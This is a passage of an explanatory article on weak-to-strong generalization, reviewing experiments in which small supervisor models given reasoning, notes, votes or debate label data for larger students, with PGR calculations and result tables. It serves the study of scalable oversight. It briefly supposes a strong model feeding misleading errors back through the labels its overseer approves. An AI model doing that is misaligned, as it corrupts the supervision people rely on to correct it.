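# Giving weak supervisors reasoning time, retrieval and scaffolding in weak-to-strong experiments

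## How weak-to-strong experiments work and what the small labeler lacks

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from a less capable teacher and ends up better at it than the teacher. AI safety researchers study it because they expect to need it. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate or compare answers, then training the model towards the answers people prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. It may fail when a model writes a million lines of code too intricate for any rater to follow. Experiments on that situation are hard to score because nobody has the correct answers.

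In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed an experiment in which a small model stands in for human overseers and a large model for the system they oversee. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how well the large model performs after learning from the small model's flawed labels.

In most of these experiments, the small model labels each item at once, without notes, references or a chance to check its answer. A careful person checking difficult work can think it over, look things up, run a calculation and ask a colleague. Giving the small model some of those aids might improve its labels. Two separate questions are whether the large model would then improve too and whether the aided small model would be a better stand-in for a person.

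### From small labeler to large student

The basic recipe starts from a dataset with known answers.

1. Researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of one half. (Fine-tuning means further training on one particular task.) The result is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half. Its weak labels include its mistakes.
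3. Researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. The result is the strong student.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the teaching.

All three models take the same held-out test. Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

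$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. The open research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would score 0, so the effect depends on the student imitating its supervisor somewhat imperfectly. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the large model already represents the task well from pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task the trainer wants.

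Their main result dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's largest model. On 22 public language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from the labels of a GPT-2-level supervisor, and close to 80% with an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors and passed 40% only when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, students usually recovered about 10%. EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and got a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

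Lang, Huang and Li (2026) still follow this design almost exactly in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues use the same formula in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to score research that AI agents carried out on their own.

### One label and no working

The form of the weak label matters more here than the size of the model that produces it. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became a set of question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect. They then replaced the model's last layer, which normally picks the next word, with a small classifier that has two outputs. The supervisor reads each pair once and outputs two probabilities, say 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect", and the student gets nothing else from it. The supervisor can't write out intermediate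 steps or go back and revise its answer.

Their other two tasks let the supervisor output little more. In reward modeling, the supervisor gives each reply a single number, and the difference between the two numbers becomes the label. In chess, it generates text, but only one move, its most likely guess. Lang and colleagues kept the two-output classifier. Wen and colleagues met the same restriction with the strong model. When they moved a method to a production model, they read its preferences from a single-token choice between A and B and found the signal too weak to correct any labels. Their list of things they had not tried includes having the model reason before it chooses.

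The supervisor is trained on thousands of examples with correct answers, which human raters seldom get, but it is otherwise poorly equipped. The main differences from human supervision that Burns and colleagues name are how easily the student can imitate the supervisor's errors and what the student's pretraining data contained. They do not include time to think among these differences.

The aids that could fill this gap fall into a few kinds:

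- *Chain of thought*: the model writes out reasoning before its final answer.
- *Repeated sampling*: the model answers the same question several times with some randomness. A majority vote keeps the most frequent answer, and the amount of disagreement gives a rough measure of confidence.
- *Retrieval*: a program fetches text from an outside source and shows it to the model before it answers.
- *Tools*: the model issues a command, such as a search or a piece of code to run, and reads what comes back.
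- *Help from another model*: a second model criticises an answer, argues for one (consultancy), or argues against a third model in front of the supervisor (debate).

A scaffold is any fixed procedure that combines such steps in sequence. All of these aids use inference compute, meaning computation done when answering rather than in training. Most also need a supervisor that generates text. Retrieval can work with a two-output classifier because it only lengthens the input, but a classifier cannot produce a chain of thought or call a search engine. Adding an aid therefore often means replacing the classifier with a model that generates text, and an experimenter who does both at once changes two variables.

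### Four routes from the aid to the student

Suppose a student does better after its supervisor got help. Four quite different things could be responsible.

The most obvious possible explanation is that more of the labels are correct. The student would then have fewer wrong targets to learn, which would account for most of the effect.

A less obvious difference is the kind of error the small labeler makes. Burns and colleagues built several sets of artificial weak labels with the same error rate, but placed the errors on random items in one set, on the longest items in another, and where the ceiling model was least sure in a third. PGR varied widely between the sets. In a simplified version, a student that could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes barely improved on the supervisor. When the same number of mistakes fell at random, the student could not learn them, so it learned the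 task instead and ended up far more accurate than its labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give this an exact form for a simple kind of student. Write the supervisor's output as $f + e$, the correct answer plus an error, and suppose the student can represent only some functions. Split the error into a part the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part it cannot, $e_\perp$. In mean squared error,

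$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits $e_\parallel$ in full and filters out $e_\perp$. In one of their examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, and the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The proof covers linear students and squared error, so for a fine-tuned language model it is a guide and not a theorem.

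It is still useful for comparing aids. An aid that removes only $e_\perp$ improves the labels but not the student. Majority voting may be such an aid, because it cancels errors that vary between samples, which the student would partly average away anyway, and keeps the errors the supervisor makes every time, which the student can learn. Retrieval could remove those repeated errors instead, since a missing fact causes the same error on every attempt. Experiments would have to test both predictions.

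An aid can also affect the student through the supervisor's reasoning text. If the supervisor writes a chain of thought, the researcher can train the student on that reasoning as well as on the answer. The student's gain may then come from learning a method of working rather than from better labels. Training a second student on the final answers alone separates the two effects.

Finally, the supervisor may be passing on **knowledge borrowed from the strong model**. This can happen whenever the student, or a copy of it, helps the supervisor. For one of the baselines they tuned, Wen and colleagues trained the strong student to write critiques that assist the weak teacher. This is legitimate, and people who oversee advanced systems will presumably ask AI for help too. But labels made this way partly repeat what the student already believed, and if the strong model is wrong or misleading, its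 errors return to it as labels the supervisor has approved.

Some evidence suggests that a supervisor that relies on the student for answers may have less to teach it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks and measured how much the two models' mistakes overlapped before training. Students gained more when the overlap was small (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). On test items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model (the large model trained on correct labels) got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. A supervisor can therefore teach the student things it would not have learned from correct labels, so the "ceiling" is not a strict upper limit. The study did not vary how much supervisors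 relied on students, so the effect of that reliance is inferred from a correlation.

### Which supervisor is the baseline?

When the supervisor changes, PGR depends on which supervisor score is used as the baseline. In an invented example, an unaided supervisor scores 70, its student scores 80 and the ceiling is 90, so PGR is 10/20, or 50%. With an aid, the supervisor scores 80 and its student 85. If the unaided score stays the baseline, PGR is 15/20, or 75%. If the aided score replaces it, PGR is 5/10, or 50% again.

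Both calculations are correct. The 75% is the share of the original gap that the aid and the training closed together, while the 50% measures how far the student got beyond the labels it actually saw. The 75% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use the aid. Someone studying generalization needs the 50%, along with the fact that the student's lead over its own teacher shrank from ten points to five.

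Published results from Lang and colleagues show the same pattern. They trained one 14-billion-parameter student on labels from GPT-2 and another on labels from the stronger Qwen-1.8B, using science questions from the SciQ dataset. The stronger supervisor was a larger model, not an aided one, but the effect on PGR is the same. The last column below is recalculated from their scores.

| Case | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR from its own supervisor | PGR from the weaker supervisor |
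|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, unaided | 70 | 80 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Invented, aided | 80 | 85 | 90 | 50% | 75% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 labels | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46% | 46% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B labels | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 45% | 82% |

The SciQ student improved by ten points, but PGR as usually computed fell slightly, so a reader who looked only at PGR would conclude that better labels had not helped.

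Other papers use different baselines. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) has several supervisors and therefore no single weak score, so it averages the PGRs computed against each of them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) measure "recovery" from the student's score before any training. In one of their settings, the teacher scored 43.1, the untrained student 73.8, the student trained on randomly chosen weak labels 74.7, and the student trained on correct labels 81.2. By their measure, the weak labels recovered 12% of the possible gain. The standard PGR formula gives 83%, because it also counts the student's lead over the teacher before training.

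The safest figure to read first is the difference in score between the student trained on aided labels and the student trained on unaided ones, because it doesn't depend on a baseline. In the invented example, this difference is five points.

### What a sound test has to compare

An experiment that can attribute a gain to an aid needs at least these pieces:

- **Aided and unaided labels on the same items**, checked against the correct answers, with a record of which items went wrong and not only how many.
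- **A student trained on each set**, with the same training procedure. If the aided set contains reasoning, a further student should learn from its answers alone.
- **A ceiling in the same answer format.** If the student learns to reason before answering, the ceiling model must do so too. Burns and colleagues faced a version of this when they added a preparatory training step for reward models. The step also helped models that learned from correct labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model as well. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, and the adjusted ceiling is what makes the rise credible.
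- **The compute spent on each label.** Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found across eight open models that the best achievable performance kept rising with the inference budget, so "aided" means little without a number attached. Costs also differ by method. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a vote over existing answers uses no further tokens, while asking a model to judge them can cost as much as another answer. Time is worth recording too, as *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) does in comparing one-shot answers with a scaffold that plans, calls tools and revises.
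- **Who supplied the help**: the supervisor itself, an outside source, a third model or the student.

Experiments should also report the untrained student's score, as the 12% and 83% figures show. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds another comparison, with a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels available. If that model scores higher than the student trained on weak labels, the weak supervisor was unnecessary.

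### When the aid closes the gap

The experiment is supposed to simulate overseers who are much less capable than the system they oversee. Aiding only the supervisor narrows that gap, and a very effective aid can close it, so that the experiment no longer simulates this kind of oversight. The risk seems greatest with small models. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they gain most from extra inference compute. With about nine seconds of compute, a 4-billion-parameter model matched a 32-billion-parameter one on one benchmark and beat it on two others. If those two models were supervisor and student, the aided supervisor would be at least as good as the student on those benchmarks.

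PGR becomes less reliable before that point. In the SciQ results above, a one-point change in student accuracy moves PGR by about 3.5 points under the GPT-2 supervisor and by more than 10 under the stronger one, so the same noise in accuracy has about three times the effect on PGR. The formula stops making sense once the supervisor passes the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 92, the student scores 91 and the ceiling is 90, PGR is 50% even though the student is worse than its teacher.

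In a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Ansh describes the difficulty as a conflict between two research programmes. One strengthens the overseer, often with AI help, and needs weak models that can at least follow instructions. The other improves how the student generalizes from poor labels, and is most interesting when the gap between supervisor and student is large. The gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 is huge, but that supervisor is far too weak to use a critique or a debate. When Ansh wrote the post, models that could use such help were too close to the best available for the gap to be large. Ansh still wants researchers to treat the two programmes as one and to compare any new technique with baselines from both.

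Experimenters can keep a gap between supervisor and student in several ways. They can choose the two models with the gap in mind, as Wen and colleagues did when they picked a supervisor that beats chance and a student that does much better. If the supervisor is given aids, the gap that matters is the one that remains with those aids. Experimenters can also give the student and the ceiling model the same aids, or use harder tasks, which can leave a large gap even when the supervisor reasons in writing. In one experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the mathematics teacher writes out full solutions but scores only about 4% on competition problems, while the larger student scores 19% before training and 27% after training on correct answers.

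## Small teachers that write out their reasoning

A small model that labels mathematics problems has to generate text rather than choose between two outputs, because the answer could be any number. It can write either the final answer alone or a worked solution that ends in the answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Students trained on worked solutions did far better, but the two conditions differed in several ways besides whether the supervisor wrote out its reasoning.

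### Worked solutions and bare answers

The supervisor was apparently Llama 3 8B Instruct and the student Llama 3 70B. (The paper labels this comparison as one of DeepSeek models, but the worked-solution scores are identical to its Llama 3 results.)

| Test and labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worked solutions | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.36 | 7% |
| GSM8K, bare answers | 14.6 | 13.64 | 30.93 | −6% |
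| MATH, worked solutions | 23.8 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 36% |
| MATH, bare answers | unclear | 11.4 | unclear | unclear |

The last row has gaps because the paper repeats GSM8K's supervisor and ceiling scores under MATH. The MATH test has 500 questions, so its scores must be multiples of 0.2, which rules out 30.93. The printed PGR of −31.8% also doesn't follow from the printed scores.

When trained on worked solutions, the student scored 0.4 points higher than its supervisor on GSM8K, a difference of about five problems out of 1,319. When trained on bare answers, it scored slightly lower than its supervisor. Shi and colleagues argue that a student can check each step of a worked solution and learn how to break a problem down, but can learn only the wrong number from an incorrect bare answer.

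The ceiling scores point to a simpler cause, which is that a model trained on bare numbers answers test questions with bare numbers. Even a 70-billion-parameter model gets most multi-step word problems wrong if it can't write out its working first. The weak supervisor has no influence on the ceiling model, yet that model's score still fell from 80.36 to 30.93 when its training data left out the working. The student's score fell by 62 points and the ceiling's by 49, so most of the student's fall would probably have happened even with a perfect supervisor.

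Switching from written reasoning to bare answers made the supervisor much less accurate, removed the reasoning from the student's training data and stopped the student from reasoning on the test. Only the change in the supervisor's accuracy corresponds to giving a human rater more time. Even that change is hard to estimate, because Shi and colleagues describe the bare answers as "manually constructed" and do not report how many were correct.

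### Picking out the better solutions

Worked solutions alone produced little weak-to-strong generalization on GSM8K, as Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had found earlier in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. They used three small models as supervisors and followed the standard recipe, training Llama 2 70B on every solution each supervisor wrote, right or wrong. On GSM8K this recovered between 8% and 22% of the gap, depending on the supervisor. On MATH, the student trained on solutions from Gemma-2b, the weakest supervisor on GSM8K, scored 10.0, below Gemma-2b's own 11.6.

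Their remedy has the student help decide which solutions to learn from:

1. The researchers put four of the supervisor's solutions, picked at random, into the student's prompt as examples. The student then solves every training problem itself.
2. They keep a problem only if both models reach the same final answer. Two different models seldom arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement suggests that the answer is right.
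3. They fine-tune the student on the solutions to those problems, taking the supervisor's, the student's own or both. On GSM8K they run a second round with the improved students.

The filter works well when the problems are easy enough. Gemma-2b solves only 25% of the GSM8K test problems, but 88% of the answers that passed its filter were correct. On MATH, with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, only 46% of the answers that passed were correct.

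After this selection, Yang and colleagues add a round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. They sample ten solutions per problem from the improved student and treat an answer as correct if at least six of the ten reach it. If the supervisor's solution has that answer, it is preferred, and a student solution with a different answer is rejected. Otherwise, the supervisor's solution is rejected. They then train the student to favor the preferred kind of solution. In one of their examples, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor overlooks "twice" and answers 15, while the student's samples agree on 25, so the student is trained to avoid that specific mistake.

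| Supervisor (GSM8K) | Its own score | Student, all solutions | Student, selected solutions | Student, with contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 56.03 | 64.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.81 | 42.38 | 62.62 | 68.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.51 | 61.33 | 68.39 | 72.18 |

(The selected-solutions column uses both models' solutions, and the last column gives the better of two contrast methods.)

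These are large gains, but much of the improvement seems to come from the student. When asked only to think step by step, Llama 2 70B scored 18.35 on GSM8K. With four Gemma-2b solutions in its prompt and no training, it scored 56.48. Fine-tuning on all 7,000 Gemma-2b solutions raised its score only to 29.04. This fits Burns and colleagues' favoured explanation, that weak labels mainly show a capable model what is wanted. Fine-tuning on thousands of flawed solutions seems to have taught the student the small model's mistakes as well.

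The supervisor's solutions help somewhat in the contrast round. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, pairs that included its solutions raised the student from 62.62 to 66.19. When both halves of every pair came from the student, the same training method left it at 62.40. The contrasts were less reliable on MATH, where the student gained one to two points with one training method and lost about as much with the other. In a test meant to be closer to future conditions, Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on olympiad-level questions. The full method beat training on all the weak solutions by 3.19 points, or ten questions out of 313.

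Because the student helps choose its own labels, this method depends on the student's errors being scattered. If a strong model gives the same wrong answer in six samples out of ten, it will treat that answer as correct and reject the supervisor's different answer. Shi and colleagues avoid this in their first stage by keeping a problem only if enough of the supervisor's ten sampled solutions agree. This raised their student's GSM8K score from 75.2 to 80.28, and having the student answer the discarded problems added only about another point. But when they required unanimous agreement on MATH, the student scored 22.6, below its supervisor, because the filter had removed most of the hard problems.

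### Small models trained to reason at length

The supervisors described so far wrote fairly ordinary solutions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used small models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. In this training, a model attempts many problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened, which tends to produce longer and more orderly reasoning. The supervisors and students were all Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for the supervisors and 7, 14 and 32 billion for the students. Each supervisor wrote one solution to every training problem, and the student learned to imitate the whole text.

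Yuan and colleagues compared three training sets: all of the supervisor's solutions, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with an incorrect one. The scores below are averages over five tests. Four are mainly mathematics, and the fifth, GPQA, has graduate-level science questions.

| Student and supervisor | Supervisor | Student before training | All solutions | Correct only | Incorrect only |
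|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, taught by 1.5B | 30.86 | 30.71 | 45.57 | 50.76 | 43.77 |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 50.47 | 35.91 | 50.02 | 53.18 | 50.28 |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 54.71 | 38.92 | 58.73 | 59.83 | 55.94 |

The first pair is a real case of weak-to-strong generalization because the student finished about 15 points above its supervisor. In the other two pairs, the supervisor is smaller than the student but scored far higher before the student was trained. The 14B student trained on all solutions never quite matched its 7B supervisor.

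To estimate the ceiling, Yuan and colleagues trained the 7B student directly with reinforcement learning, and it scored 80.2 on the MATH test. It scored 79.0 after learning instead from the 1.5B supervisor's correct solutions. The supervisor scored 59.0, so imitation recovered 94% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On the AMC competition test, the imitating student scored 62.5 against 57.5 for reinforcement learning, a lead of only two problems out of 40. Imitation took about one twenty-fifth as much training time as reinforcement learning. Saving time this way depends on having a suitable supervisor, and Yuan and colleagues used one that another project had already trained.

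The 94% result also depends on having an answer key to identify the correct solutions. Without one, an overseer can only use the full set, which with the 1.5B supervisor gave 71.2 on MATH, or 58% of the gap.

A weaker supervisor can make the student worse. The 0.5B model scores 32.2 on MATH, and training on all of its solutions lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2 to 52.0. This still counts as recovering 41% of the gap under the paper's formula, which, like PGR, leaves out the student's score before training. Training on only the correct solutions raised the student's score to 69.2.

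### What a wrong solution can teach

The incorrect-only results are the most useful for separating the effect of the labels from that of the reasoning. The 7B student improved by 13 points on average even though every final answer in that training set was wrong, so correct labels can't explain the gain.

One explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model has to count certain chains of nested subsets of the numbers 1 to 10 and report the last digit of the total. The small supervisor correctly reduces the problem to

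$$2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10},$$

and then slips on a single term. It takes $5^{10}$ to end in 0, when every power of 5 ends in 5, and so it answers 0 instead of 5. As a bare label, the 0 is simply wrong. As a worked solution, it contains the whole method and one arithmetic error. The trained student follows the same method on this problem and gets the arithmetic right.

The student may also learn a general habit of writing more before it answers. In the paper's length comparison, the 7B student's responses grew from 883 to 1,546 tokens (word pieces) after it learned from the 1.5B model. That would let the student use more inference compute on every test question, whether or not the supervisor's solutions were good.

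Part of the gain probably comes from the student learning to format its answers. The 7B student scored 14% on GPQA before training and 36% after training on incorrect solutions. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives 25%. A score as low as 14% suggests that the untrained model often failed to give an answer the grader could parse.

Correct answers still help, as all three students scored about 3 to 7 points higher when trained on the correct-only set than on the incorrect-only set. According to the paper's text, the incorrect-only set beat the full set for the 7B student, but its reported score is 1.8 points lower. The correct-only and incorrect-only sets also probably differ in size, and they contain different problems because a supervisor fails more often on hard ones. A fairer comparison would pair a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

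Another comparison uses the same 7B student model with different supervisors. A 1.5B supervisor trained to reason scored 27.5 on AMC by itself, while a 32B supervisor without that training scored 42.5. Yet the student taught by the 1.5B supervisor scored higher on AMC, with 52.5 against 40 for the student taught by the 32B supervisor. It also scored higher on MATH, with 71.2 against 67.2. Among supervisors without reasoning training, increasing the size from 1.5B to 32B hardly changed the student's results.

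Yuan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. Their result does show that a less accurate supervisor can be better to imitate. But the 32B model was also told to reason step by step, so the experiment compares two kinds of reasoning text and doesn't test whether reasoning is better than no reasoning. It also concerns what makes good training text, which could differ from what makes a good label.

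### Reasoning in turns

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) trained a small model specifically to write reasoning that helps another model. The small model, which they call the weak teacher, and a student take turns extending a single chain of thought. The student writes a short opening passage, the teacher continues it, and so on until the reasoning ends. The student then writes the final answer.

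During training, the student is a frozen copy of the small model, meaning that its weights do not change. The teacher receives a reward of 1 if the student's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and only the teacher's own passages count in the update. A passage $z$ that follows the reasoning so far, $h$, is therefore worth

$$Q(h, z) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, z],$$

the chance that the student ends up with the right answer if the reasoning continues from there. The passage doesn't have to contain the solution. After training, the researchers replace the small student with a larger one and change neither model any further.

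They first tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, on 128 mathematics questions and 128 logic questions.

| Teacher working with the 4B student | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| 1.7B, no extra training | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.7B, trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| 1.7B, trained with Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

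With the Allspark teacher, the student answered two more logic questions and one fewer mathematics question correctly than it did alone, which is no clear improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the small model better at mathematics by itself, but pairing it with the larger model lowered the larger model's score by seven points. Training the teacher on the student's result removed nearly all of that loss. These results come from one training run per method, and the researchers used the same questions to choose which version of the Allspark teacher to keep.

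Results were better with much larger models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. The teacher, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters, and the student, Inkling, has 975 billion. The best score over several settings rose from 78.1% for Inkling alone to 81.6% with the teacher. The same teacher raised the score of Kimi K2.6, from a different developer, by 11.5 points, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on how long it was set to think.

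Some of the gain on Kimi and Nemotron may come from the procedure around the models. In the paired runs, a program stops the reasoning at a limit and asks the student for an answer. A student working alone has to stop by itself and may run out of room before it answers. A control with an untrained teacher would help separate the effect of the procedure from that of the teacher's training. Liang and colleagues ran one for Inkling at an earlier stage of training. The student scored 75.0 alone, 66.7 with the untrained teacher and 76.0 with the trained one, which is one more puzzle out of 96 than it solved alone. They estimate that an Inkling run with the teacher costs 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as one without it at the same effort setting.

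In Allspark, the strong student never trains on weak labels and there is no PGR to compute, so it is not a weak-to-strong experiment in the usual sense. It does show that a model that is not a good solver can still write text that helps a stronger one, and that researchers can train for that usefulness directly. The teacher can also mislead the student. In one coding task, the student alone correctly turned numbers into English words, but with the teacher it adopted a faulty list of tens and printed "eighty-nine" for 99.

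### When shorter reasoning teaches better

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found that a teacher model did better with less reasoning. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro carry out 3,000 tasks on six websites, such as a forum and an online shop, and used the successful attempts to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to operate websites. Gemini's success rate rose on all six sites when they lowered its thinking budget, the amount of reasoning it may do before acting.

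Lù and Reddy offer two explanations for why this makes better teaching data. Long reasoning may lead the teacher into mistakes, and the teacher's own success rates support this. Short reasoning may also be easier for the student to learn from. The teacher is far stronger than the student, scoring 51.2% on WebArena, a test of website tasks, while the student scored 31.0% before training. A model that is already good at a task may lose little from reasoning less. A small supervisor working near the limit of its ability could respond quite differently, so the result is a reason to vary the thinking budget in weak-to-strong experiments, but it doesn't predict what they would find.

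Another result from the same project tests the value of reasoning text more directly. The student scored 41.5% on WebArena after training on 2,322 successful attempts that included the teacher's reasoning, a gain of 10.5 points. When the reasoning was removed from those attempts, the student scored 33.6%, losing 7.9 points of that gain. The quality of the teacher's actions was the same in both cases, because it had reasoned before acting in both.

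### Letting the supervisor reason in private

The experiments by Shi, Yang, Yuan and their respective colleagues all lack the control that would isolate the effect of the supervisor's reasoning, which is a student trained only on the final labels of a supervisor that reasoned first. Comparing this student with one trained on the same supervisor's instant labels would measure how reasoning changes the labels and, through them, the student. Comparing it with a student also given the reasoning would measure what the text adds. Burns and colleagues used only instant labels, from a classifier. Yuan and colleagues always included the reasoning. Lù and Reddy trained students with and without the reasoning text, but they used a strong teacher and had no student that learned from a teacher acting without reasoning first.

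The distinction matters because human supervision comes in both forms. People who rate chatbot replies usually provide only a rating, while people who write worked solutions for training also provide their reasoning. The gains in this section mostly concern the second kind of work, and they don't show whether a strong model would learn more from a rater's verdicts if the rater had longer to think.

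Deleting the reasoning from a mathematics dataset would not be enough for a good test. In Shi's GSM8K experiment, a student trained on correct answers without reasoning scored only 30.93, so even a flawless supervisor could have raised its score by no more than about 17 points. The students need to answer test questions in the same way whatever labels they learn from, which can be arranged in at least two ways.

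One option is to return to yes-or-no questions. The supervisor sees a problem with a proposed solution, reasons about it in writing and reports how likely the solution is to be correct. Every student is a two-output classifier, as in the original experiments, so only the labels differ. The unaided supervisor should then be the same text-generating model, told to answer immediately.

The other is reinforcement learning with weak labels. The student writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its final answer matches the supervisor's. It can therefore reason on the test in every condition without having read the supervisor's text. This is closer to how developers train current reasoning models, but it also rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's mistakes, so the researchers would have to check which wrong answers it had learned.

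## One small labeler given notes, votes and debates

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, nearly ran this kind of control, though with aids other than private reasoning. Their student is a two-output classifier that learns from yes-or-no labels and never receives the text behind them. The supervisor is the same text-generating model with and without the aid, so almost nothing else changes.

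The task is to judge answers to science questions from SciQ. Each question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Sang and colleagues use Qwen-1.8B-chat as the supervisor without fine-tuning it on the task. It replies in words, and a simple rule turns "Yes" or "No" into a label. The student is Qwen-7B, and an untrained copy of the same model serves as the helper. Each student trains on 5,000 weakly labeled items, half labeled correct and half labeled incorrect.

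| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor | Student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.150 |
| Background notes | 0.749 | 0.848 | 0.099 |
| Notes, with a vote over 11 runs | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.083 |
| Debate, after round 1 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.177 |
| Debate, after round 2 | 0.662 | 0.822 | 0.160 |
| Debate, after round 3 | 0.667 | 0.822 | 0.155 |

These are single scores without error bars. The test set apparently has 2,000 items, so each student's score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The supervisor's seven-point gain from notes is far too large to be due to chance. The student's gain of 2.2 points, or 44 items, is probably real. Differences of half a point between students could easily be due to chance.

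### Notes from the larger model

The notes come about in three steps:

1. The supervisor writes up to 30 words of background on some randomly chosen questions. These only show the helper what a note looks like, because the helper is a base model, trained to continue text and not to follow instructions.
2. The helper reads a few of these examples and writes a note for each new question. It does not see the proposed answer.
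3. The supervisor reads the note, the question and the proposed answer, and replies "Yes" or "No".

Accuracy rose in four of the five subjects, most of all in chemistry.

Sang and colleagues did not train a student on correct labels, so they have no strong ceiling and no PGR. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) provide a rough ceiling in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they fine-tuned Qwen-7B on correct SciQ labels and got 90.0%. With that ceiling, the unaided supervisor's student recovered about 67% of the gap. The student of the supervisor with notes recovered 66% with the supervisor's aided score as the baseline, or 77% with the unaided score. As with larger supervisors on SciQ, the usual PGR, which uses the aided score, stays flat while the student improves.

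Sang and colleagues also put five of the supervisor's labeled examples into the prompt of the student, Qwen-7B, and had it label the test items without any training. It scored 0.819 with examples from the unaided supervisor and 0.821 with examples from the aided one. Picking examples similar to the test question raised the unaided score to 0.827, so the choice of examples mattered more than the quality of their labels. Attaching a confidence score to each example raised the original scores to 0.836 and 0.843. With five imperfectly labeled examples, Qwen-7B did nearly as well as it did after fine-tuning on 5,000, which suggests that it had already learned most of the science.

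This makes the result with notes harder to interpret. With five examples in its prompt, the helper judges SciQ answers better than the supervisor does, even when the supervisor has read the helper's notes. Someone who only wanted accurate labels could have used the helper's answers directly. The experiment is interesting as a model of oversight only if the supervisor adds something of its own, and none of the results isolates that contribution. One could take the labels that changed when the supervisor read a note and count how many match the answer the helper gives alone. If nearly all of them do, the student was mostly being trained on answers it would already have given.

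For the same reason, the notes are a poor substitute for retrieval, even though both give the supervisor a relevant passage to read before it decides. Qwen-7B writes the notes from memory, so when it misremembers a fact, the note contains the mistake. The supervisor has nothing to check the note against, and the student starts from the same weights that produced the mistake. A textbook passage can also be wrong, but its errors are not especially likely to match the student's. Notes written by a model with the student's starting weights probably also make the supervisor's mistakes more like the student's. Goel and colleagues linked this similarity to smaller gains, but Sang and colleagues did not measure it.

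### A debate that made the labels worse

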